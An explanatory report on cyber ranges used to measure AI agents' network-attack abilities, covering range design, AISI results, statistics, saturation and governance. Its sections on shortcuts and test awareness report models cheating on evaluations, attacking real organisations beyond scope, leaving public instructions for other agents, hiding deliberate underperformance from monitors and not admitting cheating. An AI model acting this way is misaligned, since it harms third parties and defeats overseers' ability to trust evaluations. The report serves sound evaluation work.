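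The intrusion challenge was harder to clean up, because most of the detectors spent several weeks learning what was normal on the network. The team had added about 400 machines of its own, and a detector might have learned to flag anything they sent. To prevent this, the team ran scripted users on those machines that logged in, exchanged mail and visited common websites, and it scattered the machines' addresses among those in the background traffic. The commands that controlled the scripts travelled through separate network cards, which the detectors did not monitor.

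The challenge measured how well the detectors noticed attacks on other machines. An intruder might also attack the detector itself, for instance by sending small amounts of suspicious traffic during the learning weeks until the detector treated it as normal. A range could measure the effect of this form of poisoning as a testbed does, by comparing results with and without it. Oak Ridge has also used its range for research on adversarial machine learning.

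### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's two ranges, presented in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), test the attacker instead. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the design of one of them, The Last Ones. The agent must copy sensitive data out of a protected database inside a company's network. This requires exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out what an unfamiliar program does without its source code. The attack has 32 steps, which the designers group into nine milestones.

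The agent works from Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools, plus some additional software. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. None of the models tested could hold that much text at once, so the harness replaces older parts of the record with summaries. The harness also reports to the agent whether the whole task is complete, but gives no hints about partial progress.

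Later steps in such a long chain depend on earlier ones, so an agent that gets stuck at step 12 never attempts step 20, even if it could have completed it. To test the later steps separately, a builder could start extra runs from a saved state further along the chain.

AISI describes both ranges as small, undefended company networks. In a statement carried by Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, it called The Last Ones "a first step" towards measuring attacks that take experts hours, days or weeks.

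The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Such systems run physical equipment, so a range like this can test whether an agent understands the physical process well enough to disrupt it. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview has since completed both ranges, and AISI is building harder ones with active defences.

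### What can builders automate?

Expert labour is a large part of the cost of a range. For example, six security specialists, each with more than five years' experience, worked on AgentCyberRange. Three projects from 2026 automate different parts of the work.

| Project | What the software does | Evidence that an attacker can succeed | Do defenders act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCyberRange | Starts expert-built networks, runs agents, checks results and resets | Reference exploits for web tasks, but no described run of each full network route | In some networks |
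| RangeFactory | Combines known flaws into new networks | An AI agent completed every route that the project kept | None described |
| Dynamic Cyber Ranges | Adds AI defenders to existing networks | An AI attacker first ran without a defender | Yes |

Two flaws that can each be exploited alone may not work in sequence. For example, if the first only lets an attacker read files, the attacker can't go on to exploit a second that requires running commands. To address this, RangeFactory's AI agents attacked 257 packaged flaws one at a time, succeeded with 239, and recorded what access each one required and provided. Another component fitted the flaws into three-layer network templates and rejected 92% of the combinations as incompatible. An agent with notes from the earlier attacks then tried to attack the remaining 1,840 networks from start to finish. The project kept 1,148 networks, which cover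 287 attack routes in four network sizes each.

The last stage was necessary. Of 200 candidate networks sampled, 190 passed a check that everything was running properly, but the agent completed the attack in only 120. The first check alone would have let through 70 networks in which the attack had not been shown to work.

A failed attempt doesn't prove that a network is unsolvable. When Jiang and colleagues gave 150 rejected networks to a different model, it solved 12. The filter therefore discards some hard but valid networks and favours those that a current agent can solve, which is a problem for a benchmark meant to find the limits of future agents. The routes are also simple chains of publicly known flaws, with little of the connecting story that Ghanem wants.

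When agents fail to complete a route through an expert-built network, the route itself may be broken. One AgentCyberRange route requires the agent to take over a company wiki, find passwords in it, use them to read source code, and exploit a flaw in that code. No agent completed it without hints. Liu and colleagues blame the agents' poor information-gathering, and their logs support this, since the agents didn't search the wiki systematically. But a recorded run by a human expert would have ruled out a fault later in the route.

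In Dynamic Cyber Ranges, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues worry that fixed networks will become too easy. They argue that AI defenders would keep the tests difficult, because defenders improve along with attackers. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or CYBER RANGES, which supplies ranges, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

In a 30-machine network, an attacking agent captured 20 of 30 flags when nobody defended. It never found the way to the other ten, so this run did not show that they could be captured. A defender on just one machine made little difference, partly because the attacker could use other web servers with the same flaw. The attacker captured no flags when every machine had a defender, or when one defender had administrator access to all of them.

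The defenders achieved this with firewall rules that made every server unreachable. At Marlow Parcels, such rules would stop customers from tracking their deliveries. The experiment's score was based only on flags, so blocking all access earned a perfect score. A range with active defenders also needs simulated customers and a penalty for cutting them off.

Active defenders also make results harder to compare over time, because an attacker's score can fall when the attacker gets worse or when the defender gets better. Testers can use the same defender version every year, but then the test no longer gets harder as defenders improve. Running each attack with and without a defender, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did, at least shows how much the defender affects the result.

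### A five-machine range for Marlow Parcels

Suppose Marlow's testers want to know whether an AI agent that starts outside the company, with only the website's address, could steal customer records. They build five machines and make them virtual machines because one has to run Windows. The agent's own machine and the harness are separate from these five.

| Machine | Segment | Normal job | Part in the test |
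|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Public | Parcel tracking | Has an outdated component with a known flaw |
| Mail server | Public | Staff email | No planted weakness |
| Office computer | Office | A simulated clerk's Windows PC | No planted weakness |
| File server | Office | Delivery reports and backups | Gives the web server's account too many rights |
| Database | Inner | Invented customer records | Holds the flag |

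The agent can reach only the public segment. The web server can send reports to the file server. Only the file server can connect to the database, which it backs up every night. Nothing has a route to the internet.

**Milestones.** The agent earns one point for each of five steps: running a command on the web server, logging in to the file server, gaining administrator rights there, reading the flag in the database, and copying the flag to its own machine. The harness checks these steps using marker files, login records, database logs and the copied flag.

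Scripts simulate the network's users. One simulates the clerk, who reads email and opens files at irregular intervals. Another simulates a customer who requests a tracking page every 10 seconds, or 720 times in a two-hour run. All five machines follow the same naming scheme and contain six months of believable files and logs. Otherwise, the agent might guess which machines matter by noticing which ones the testers had set up more carefully.

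**Defenders.** The testers plan ten runs without a defender and ten with one fixed version of an AI defender. The defender can block accounts and disconnect machines, but it fails if its actions cause more than 36 customer requests (5%) to go unanswered. Since the attacker might also bring down the website, the testers use the logs to decide who was responsible.

The harness logs every command and its output, a virtual switch records the traffic, and the defender's alerts go to a separate measurement network. All three sources use the same clock.

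To check that the range works, the testers use a script to carry out the planned attack before the first run and after every change. The script should earn all five points. The testers then fix the two planted weaknesses one at a time and run the script again. It should stop at the web server when they fix the outdated component, and at the file server when they fix the account's rights. A human tester also spends a day looking for shortcuts, such as a default password on the database.

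After each run, the harness restores all five machines from snapshots, sets their clocks and puts a new random flag in the database. It then checks that the tracking page works, that the forbidden routes are closed and that no old marker files remain. If any check fails, the next run doesn't start, so a broken range isn't recorded as a score of zero for the agent.

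## What does a score from a cyber range show?

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company, in 2 of 10 attempts. It was the second model to complete the range, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. These scores show that both agents can carry out the whole attack. They are much weaker evidence of how often the agents would succeed, and weaker still of how they would do against a real company.

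### Scores on The Last Ones

Some later models did much better. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July, Anthropic published AISI's results for an early version of Claude Opus 5, which completed it in 8 of 10. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed it in 1 of 10 in UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 for anyone to run on their own computers, according to TechInformed.

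| Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts completed | Success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | July | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |

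In each attempt, the agent had AISI's usual 100 million tokens, access to the network and a stated objective. In the joint assessment, the testers also turned off the safeguards on the American models. Those models' scores therefore measure what they can do without safeguards, and an ordinary customer would probably get less help from them.

### What can ten attempts show?

The last column of the table gives exact 95% intervals, which assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. GPT-5.5's 2 completions in 10 attempts are compatible with any success rate between 3% and 56%. At the lower end of the interval, ten attempts would produce two or more completions only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end they would produce two or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

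A score of zero is also weak evidence that an agent is incapable. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time has about a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. If testers ran 18 such agents ten times each, they could expect about one to score zero.

Comparisons between models need even more care. The two versions of Mythos Preview completed nine of twenty attempts, three by the first version and six by the second. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 37% of the time. There is other evidence that the second version improved, because it completed Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, which the first version had not. The gap between GPT-5.5's original 2 and Opus 5's 8 is harder to attribute to chance, since equally good agents would produce one that large only about 2% of the time.

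About 60 attempts would measure a 20% success rate to within 10 percentage points either way. Model fees are not a huge obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, so 60 attempts would cost about $5,100. Newer models may cost more, and someone has to review the records of all the attempts. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

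All 60 attempts would still be on one network, The Last Ones. They would show how reliably an agent attacks that network, but it might do much worse on another with different flaws. Because AISI has only a few ranges, it treats comparisons based on them as weaker evidence than comparisons based on its larger set of short tasks.

An agent with a low success rate can still be a threat if the attacker can run it repeatedly. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. This calculation assumes that a failure doesn't affect later tries, but in a monitored network the first failure may alert the defenders and make later tries less likely to succeed.

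### Why count the steps?

Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps and an agent has the same probability r of completing each one. The probability of completing the whole attack is then r³², which is about 19% when r is 95% and about 72% when r is 99%. A small improvement on each step can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

The same formula shows how much information a pass-or-fail score discards. Zero completions in ten attempts are compatible with any reliability up to about 96% per step, so the score cannot distinguish a hopeless agent from a nearly competent one. Suppose the testers also count completed steps, and the agent's true reliability is 90% per step. The agent would complete 8.7 steps on average before failing. Over ten attempts, the testers would see about 87 successful steps and 10 failures, enough to place the reliability between roughly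 82% and 95%.

Real attacks don't fit this model exactly. Some steps are harder than others, and a password the agent finds at step 5 may help it at steps 9 and 14. An agent can also retry a step until its tokens run out, so r is the chance of getting past a step within the token budget.

AISI reports that, on average, the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps. If all the steps were equally hard, those averages would imply about 4.6, 2.5 and 2.2 completions of the full range in ten attempts. The models actually completed it 3, 1 and 0 times. Ten attempts per model are too few to be sure, but this shortfall is what one would expect if some of the late steps were much harder than the early ones.

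The step where an agent stops also gives limited information about its abilities. GLM-5.2, another downloadable model, kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a stalled agent may lack the skill for that step or be unable to sustain a long plan.

Testers should also distinguish an agent's best attempt from its average. On Doing Life, a newer 23-step range, Opus 5 reached step 22 on its best attempt, one step further than any earlier model. But it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The best of many attempts tends to be better than the best of a few, so it is a poor basis for comparing models that had different numbers of attempts.

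### Nobody responds to the alarm

The most obvious objection to these scores is that AISI's ranges have no active defenders to act on alerts. The risk of being caught would compound over a long attack, as the risk of failing a step does. If defenders had a 5% chance of detecting and removing the agent at each of 32 steps, it would complete the attack only 19% of the time, even if it never failed a step.

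AISI built Doing Life partly to address this. It resembles The Last Ones, but every machine has antivirus software, old protocols are disabled, and machines must sign their traffic so that an attacker can't alter it in transit. No model had completed it by July 2026, but three reached step 21 or beyond, so these basic defences did not keep them from getting through most of the route. Doing Life has no active defenders, who might have stopped the models earlier.

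CyScenarioBench, a private set of scenarios from the security company Irregular, does include monitoring that responds to the attacker, as well as simulated employees who vary in how careful they are. Anthropic reports that Opus 5, which completed The Last Ones 80% of the time, succeeded in 33.7% of its attempts on nine of these scenarios. The defenders may explain some of that gap, but the scenarios differ from The Last Ones in other ways too.

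OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better, averaging 59% over ten scenarios in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, up from 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded at least once on nine of the ten, but a reader who saw only that figure would probably overestimate its reliability.

Irregular also gave both OpenAI models a set of short tasks. Astra scored 100% on attacking simulated networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evading detection it scored 52%, up from 51%. An undefended range therefore tests the two skills that improved but not evasion, which barely changed. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents they tested, which set off decoys and left warning signs, although some also altered their attacks to get past a machine's defences.

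AISI accounts for most of this in its conclusion. It judges that Opus 5 can attack "small enterprise networks with weak security" once it has access to them. Many small companies presumably have nobody watching their alerts at night, so the range's lack of defenders matters less for that claim than it would for a claim about a bank.

### Planted flaws and limited budgets

The Last Ones is a network of about 20 machines, deliberately built to contain a complete attack route. A real network of that size may have no such route. The agent can also infer from its instructions that the objective is achievable, which gives it a reason to keep looking, whereas a real intruder may spend days on a network with no way through.

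AISI replies that it plants the kinds of weakness that are common in real networks. This is a good response to the objection that the individual flaws are unrealistic, but it does not show how many real networks have enough of these flaws, in the right places, to form a complete attack route. A range score is an estimate of what happens if such a route exists. An estimate of overall risk would also need to include how often such routes exist.

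Hints have a large effect on scores, as they did in RangeFactory. On AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside company networks. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. Liu and colleagues used the same flaws in both cases, so much of the difficulty lay in finding them.

Token limits bias scores downward. AISI found that agents were still making progress on The Last Ones as they approached 100 million tokens, and it expects a higher limit to improve the results. Its shorter tests have a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within that limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

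AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the best models now succeed so often on the short tests that AISI can't estimate how long a task they can handle. This is a reasonable defence of the limit for measuring trends, but a criminal wouldn't necessarily stop at the same point.

Attempts with the same token limit can also differ widely in cost. An attempt that costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts could help a lot if the cheaper model failed at random, but they wouldn't help much if it always got stuck at the same step.

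### What if the model knows it's in a test?

A model that recognises a test might hold back to appear less dangerous. It might also take risks it would avoid elsewhere, because it believes nothing in the network is real. Either would make its behaviour in the range a poor guide to its behaviour outside.

Hiding a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

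Small clues can also reveal the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The number that would bind was meant to be hidden, but some interim versions inferred that it was one from a software setting whose name included "single_true". Marlow's testers gave all five machines the same style of name to avoid this kind of clue.

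OpenAI also told Astra to underperform, and it did so without its monitors noticing. Because Astra was following instructions, this shows that it can hide its abilities, but not that it tends to. Even so, the result weakens the argument that testers would notice if a model held back.

Holding back can only lower a score, so if an agent completes The Last Ones eight times in ten by legitimate means, it has the ability to do so, whatever it believed about its surroundings. A failure is harder to interpret, especially if the same model can do each step separately. Testers who want to use a low score as evidence that a model is safe therefore need other evidence too. For example, they could look for attempts in which the agent found the right route and then abandoned it for no apparent reason.

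### Shortcuts

Cheating can also inflate an agent's score. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in its analysis had sometimes tried to cheat on tests of hacking ability. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules, and the agent takes it to reach its goal by a route the task shouldn't allow. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

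According to The Decoder, the share of attempts in which models tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. It was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The GPT-5.4 figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI suspects that training details matter more than capability.

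If these rates also held on cyber ranges, between 56% and 78% of ten-attempt tests would contain at least one attempt to cheat. One successful cheat that went undetected would raise a score of 2 out of 10 to 3.

Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that were not the target, and probing the test software for the answer. One model faced a task that was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. It wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's test systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert. In separate range tests that July, AISI found that agents with internet access had acted against real people and organisations.

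When the task is to break into something, it is hard to tell a shortcut from a clever solution. AISI starts from each task's written scope and rules. Another language model then reads the full record of the attempt, including the agent's reasoning where available, and labels both the whole attempt and individual actions. AISI adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had already identified as cheating, to see how many it missed. People also review the records for the capability results that AISI publishes. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results, but it treats the rates above as lower limits because the monitor can miss cases.

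Asking a model is not a good way to find out whether it cheated. Models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the forbidden action. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

A score can be unreliable when a model judges itself. In ExploitGym, which asks agents to turn known flaws into working attacks, an AI judge has to confirm that the agent used the intended flaw. When Anthropic ran the test, it always used the model being tested as the judge. A model that treats a shortcut as legitimate during the attack may also accept it when judging.

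A more direct check is to fix the intended flaw and see whether the attack still works. OpenAI added a version of this check to SEC-bench Pro, which tests how well agents find flaws in the software that runs web pages' code. A second agent reviews the record and checks whether repairing the relevant source files disables the attack. If the attack still works after the repair, the first agent must have used another flaw.

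Using another flaw isn't always cheating, though. Suppose an agent attacking Marlow Parcels finds that the database has a default password, which the testers overlooked. A real intruder could use it too, and the database is within the scope of the test, so the attack should count. If the agent reads the flag from the harness, the attack should not count, because a real company has no harness. Looking up a published flaw in Marlow's software would be fair if the rules allow internet access, but looking up a solution to the range would not. The testers need to settle such cases before the first attempt, or they may be tempted to decide them based on the score they prefer.

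Memorized training data can inflate a score even when the agent breaks no rule. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of them in training. In one case, Astra couldn't build a working attack from the flaw it was given, so it used a different flaw it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore made a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version.

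### Real software and real systems

Irregular's FrontierCyber avoids the problems of planted flaws by testing agents on current software and hardware in which nobody has planted any. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and a mobile phone.

Irregular had sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the seven in the top category. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human predictions of difficulty are evidently only a rough guide to how well an AI agent will do.

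Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But when OpenAI's staff tested the same model, it broke into a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. It also broke into a browser after 29 hours, although experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release.

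Differences in set-up may explain much of this disagreement. OpenAI gave Astra source code, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, while Irregular reported testing in sandboxes without public internet access. The targets also differed. Someone who read only Irregular's result might have concluded that Astra could not successfully attack hardened systems, although it did succeed with a different harness and target.

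Neither group tested a whole organisation with its staff, backups and years of accumulated mistakes. AISI tried something closer to this on a government system, in a case study published in July 2026. Its engineers used frontier models to look for configuration errors in AISI's own cloud research platform. Testing a real system avoids the question of whether the network is realistic, but there is no list of known flaws to check the results against. If a model finds nothing, the engineers can't tell whether the platform is sound or the model missed something, whereas the builders of a range know at least which flaws they planted.

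## What does it take to keep a range usable?

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected to challenge AI agents for some time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, although the network had stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

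Ranges become less useful as models improve, software ages, and solutions leak. Small changes to the setup also make new scores hard to compare with old ones.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to 100% that it can no longer rank them. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with any success rate above about 74%, and 11 in 11 with any rate above about 72%, so these results can't show which Astra model is more reliable. Capture-the-flag puzzles began to saturate earlier. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which success rates on these puzzles rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that undefended ranges may saturate next, and recommends adding active defenders.

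A range can go from impossible to easy quickly, because small improvements on each step compound over a long attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved the range in every run it finished.

Builders can replace an easy range with a harder one, but they have to aim well beyond current models. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks agents could complete was doubling every eight months. It later roughly halved that doubling time, and two models then beat even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the length doubles every four months, it grows about 2.4-fold during a five-month build, so a range designed to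 be just too hard for current models would probably be too easy by the time it opened.

Generated variants take much less work to make. Software can change a network's names, passwords and layout, or assemble a new network from known flaws. This works better against memorised answers than against saturation, since an agent that can break into one such network can probably break into the others.

A saturated range still has uses. Time and cost per success can distinguish models that always succeed. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical solve of Zero Energy took a little over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's. AISI also plans to run other developers' models on the range, and some of those may fail.

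### Ageing software

A range can stop working within months, even if nobody deliberately changes it. If testers rebuild a machine with software downloaded from the internet, they may get a newer version of a program without the planted flaw. Trial licences and security certificates expire, and old packages disappear from download sites. Jiang and colleagues left 18 packaged flaws out of their generated ranges because files were missing or the flaw didn't reproduce reliably.

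Builders can prevent most of this by pinning their software images. A pinned image is an exact saved copy of a machine, identified by a checksum (a short code computed from its contents) instead of a label such as "latest". Testers also need to keep copies of the installers in case they have to rebuild the image.

Pinning takes storage space, and the frozen network gradually becomes less like the networks companies run. It can also become easier to attack. Suppose Marlow Parcels' mail server has no known weakness when the testers build the range, but in May a researcher publishes a flaw in that version. The range now has a second way in, and an agent trained after May may know about it. The testers can reasonably patch the server and treat the result as a new version of the range, or leave it alone and accept that later scores may be higher, as long as they record which they did.

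### Leaked answers

Agents can leave answers for one another, in addition to looking up published solutions or remembering them from training. During AISI's July 2026 tests, one agent posted public messages with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and AISI found that later agents had used them. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on a different model's earlier break-in. Restoring the range's own machines doesn't remove anything an agent has left outside them.

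Researchers may have good reasons to leak answers deliberately. Jiang and colleagues produced 5,541 records of agents attacking their ranges, and suggest that the records could help train future attack agents. A model trained on them would have seen worked solutions to the same networks that other researchers might use to test it.

Private tasks are the main defence against models having trained on the solutions. Ghanem says AISI commissioned its own capture-the-flag puzzles before it began adapting public ones. Testers can also put a canary string in every file that describes the solution. If a model can complete the string from its first half, it has probably trained on one of those files. This check can miss a model that saw the solution in someone else's write-up without the string.

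Outsiders find private tasks harder to trust because they can't rerun the test, find a broken route or show that the grader accepts a false success, as they could on an open range. They have to trust the operator, who may have a model or a range to sell. Liu and colleagues published AgentCyberRange because they think open ranges are becoming necessary for observing attack capabilities under reproducible conditions.

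Keeping tasks secret seems better when a score will affect whether a developer releases a model, because a leak could make the score meaningless. Openness matters more for research on how to build ranges. An operator can get some of the benefits of each by publishing one set of tasks and withholding another of similar difficulty. Suppose a new model solves 80% of the public tasks and 55% of the private ones. The private tasks may be harder, so the testers also run an older model whose training ended before the public tasks appeared. If the older model solves about half of each set, the sets are probably equally hard, and leaked answers are a likely explanation for the new model's gap.

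The operator can also publish a private range after it stops using the range for scores. If the operator published a checksum of the range's files at the start, outsiders can confirm that the released range is the one it used. To check a result before the range is released, an outside reviewer may have to inspect it under a confidentiality agreement.

### Version numbers and older models

Zero Energy also shows how a small error can change what a range measures. A misconfiguration gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder with an existing foothold would. According to Thesis9, the next version will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one inside. A model that solves the outside version 8 times in 12 won't necessarily be worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, because it will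 have had more to do.

Every score therefore needs a version number for the range, plus a record of the task text, harness, tools, token limit and exact model version. The model's name isn't enough, because the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name but different results on Cooling Tower. AISI also warns that its estimates of the best models' abilities can change with later iterations of a model.

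Corrections should leave the old results visible. The consultancy Booz Allen did this well with *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), its ranking of models by their ability to attack networks. When it tested newer models, it reprinted the original report unchanged, with an addendum stating where the new rankings replace the old.

Version numbers show that a range changed but not how much the change affected success rates. To measure that, testers have to run an older model on the new version. In an invented example, Marlow's testers run every model 100 times. An old model succeeds 30% of the time on version 1, and a new model succeeds 70% of the time on version 2, an apparent gain of 40 points. But the old model succeeds 55% of the time on version 2, so 25 of those points come from the range having become easier. Only 15 reflect a better model, and if the testers had run each model just 20 times,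 chance could easily explain a gap that small.

Running an older model can also check the builders' difficulty labels. On FrontierCyber, Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, so the labels were almost useless for predicting what that model could solve.

Developers eventually withdraw old models, and testers who depend on them lose their baseline. It makes sense to include at least one downloadable model, because testers can keep a copy and run it as long as they have suitable hardware.

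### Checks before each campaign

A campaign is a planned series of runs, often on several models. If a fault is present from the start and found only afterwards, every run may be invalid. In AISI's July tests, some agents received a misconfigured task description that led them to believe, wrongly, that they could succeed only by going outside the intended scope. AISI has since added checks that tasks are correctly specified and can be completed by the intended route.

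Testers run the reference solution, a scripted version of the planned attack, on a fresh copy of the range. The attack can succeed even if the range's documentation contains errors. Jiang and colleagues audited 150 of the networks that their agent had successfully attacked. The flaw no longer behaved like the original in four of them, and the recorded description of what an attacker needed or gained was wrong in eight.

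A range with no planted route, like Zero Energy, may have no reference solution until someone breaks in. After the first success, testers can save the agent's commands and try to replay them before later campaigns.

Someone who didn't build the range should read the task text exactly as the agent will see it and check each statement from the agent's starting machine. If the text gives an address, the address should respond, and if it mentions a tool, the tool should run. The reader should also try the connections that are supposed to fail. This might have caught the extra access in Zero Energy. No reference solution would have revealed it, because extra access doesn't make an attack fail.

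**Domain names.** If testers give an invented company the website marlowparcels.com and a real firm owns that address, an agent with internet access could attack the firm while following the testers' instructions. Testers should look up every domain in the range, including those in emails and configuration files, before each campaign, because someone may have registered one since the last check. Endings such as .test and .example are safest because internet standards reserve them so that nobody can register them, but a capable agent may infer from them that it is being tested. Testers who want a realistic address can register it themselves and keep renewing it.

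### What do ranges cost to run?

The best public figures cover model fees and running time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives medians for both models that solved Zero Energy. The last column multiplies those medians by 20 to give only a rough estimate of the total.

| Model | Median time per solve | Median model cost per solve | Twenty runs at those rates |
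|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 | 308 hours, $3,360 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 | 852 hours, $8,580 |

In this case, rerunning the older model as a baseline would cost more than twice as much as testing the new one. Testers with little money will be tempted to skip the baseline, but without it they may not be able to interpret the new score.

Evaluators may be shorter of time than of money. Ghanem says that AISI often has only a short window to test a model before its release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, but 12 runs of 15.4 hours each would take almost eight days if run one after another. To finish in time, an evaluator needs several identical copies of the range and enough servers to run them at once. SpecterOps sells this kind of hosting, but neither its prices nor AISI's server costs appear to be public.

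Expert labour is even less well documented. AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, but the five months is calendar time and doesn't show how many people were involved. For AgentCyberRange, the number of security specialists is public, but their hours apparently aren't.

Automated construction has clearer figures. Deploying one of Jiang and colleagues' candidate networks and attacking it for the first time took 16.2 minutes on average. That is about 497 hours of running time for all 1,840 candidates, or 26 minutes per network kept. These figures exclude the work of writing the software and attacking each flaw separately beforehand. No source gives an annual maintenance budget for any of these ranges, so an organisation planning its own should probably run a small pilot before setting a budget.

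### Who owns the range and its records?

Range operators have published little about their internal arrangements. General guidance is more specific about accountability. ASD's advice on AI testing environments is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise and govern the tests, such as chief information security officers. The Australian government's *Guidance for AI adoption* recommends naming and documenting who is accountable for testing AI systems, including contractors and outside suppliers.

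At Marlow, the head of security might own the range, with authority to start and stop campaigns. An engineer could propose a change, but someone else should approve it, rerun the reference solution and assign the new version number. For an urgent safety fix, the engineer could stop the range and make the change without waiting for approval, then get it reviewed before the next run. If a contractor hosts the range, the contract should say who owns the images and logs and what happens to them when the contract ends.

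InfoGovANZ's *AI Testing Plan Template* (2025), from an information-governance network in Australia and New Zealand, is a useful starting point for the paperwork. It has entries for who runs each test, where the scripts and results are stored, what triggers a retest, and how to reverse a change. It ties retention periods to an organisation's existing records rules and sets no specific period for range logs.

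The retention periods in those rules may be too short for agent tests. After the July incident, AISI began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, which is possible only where the logs still exist. A reasonable minimum would be to keep full logs for as long as anyone relies on the score, and for a few years afterwards. Few people should have access, because the logs may contain working attacks and stolen passwords. The person who built the scenario should not be in charge of the logs, because they might want to explain away an embarrassing run.

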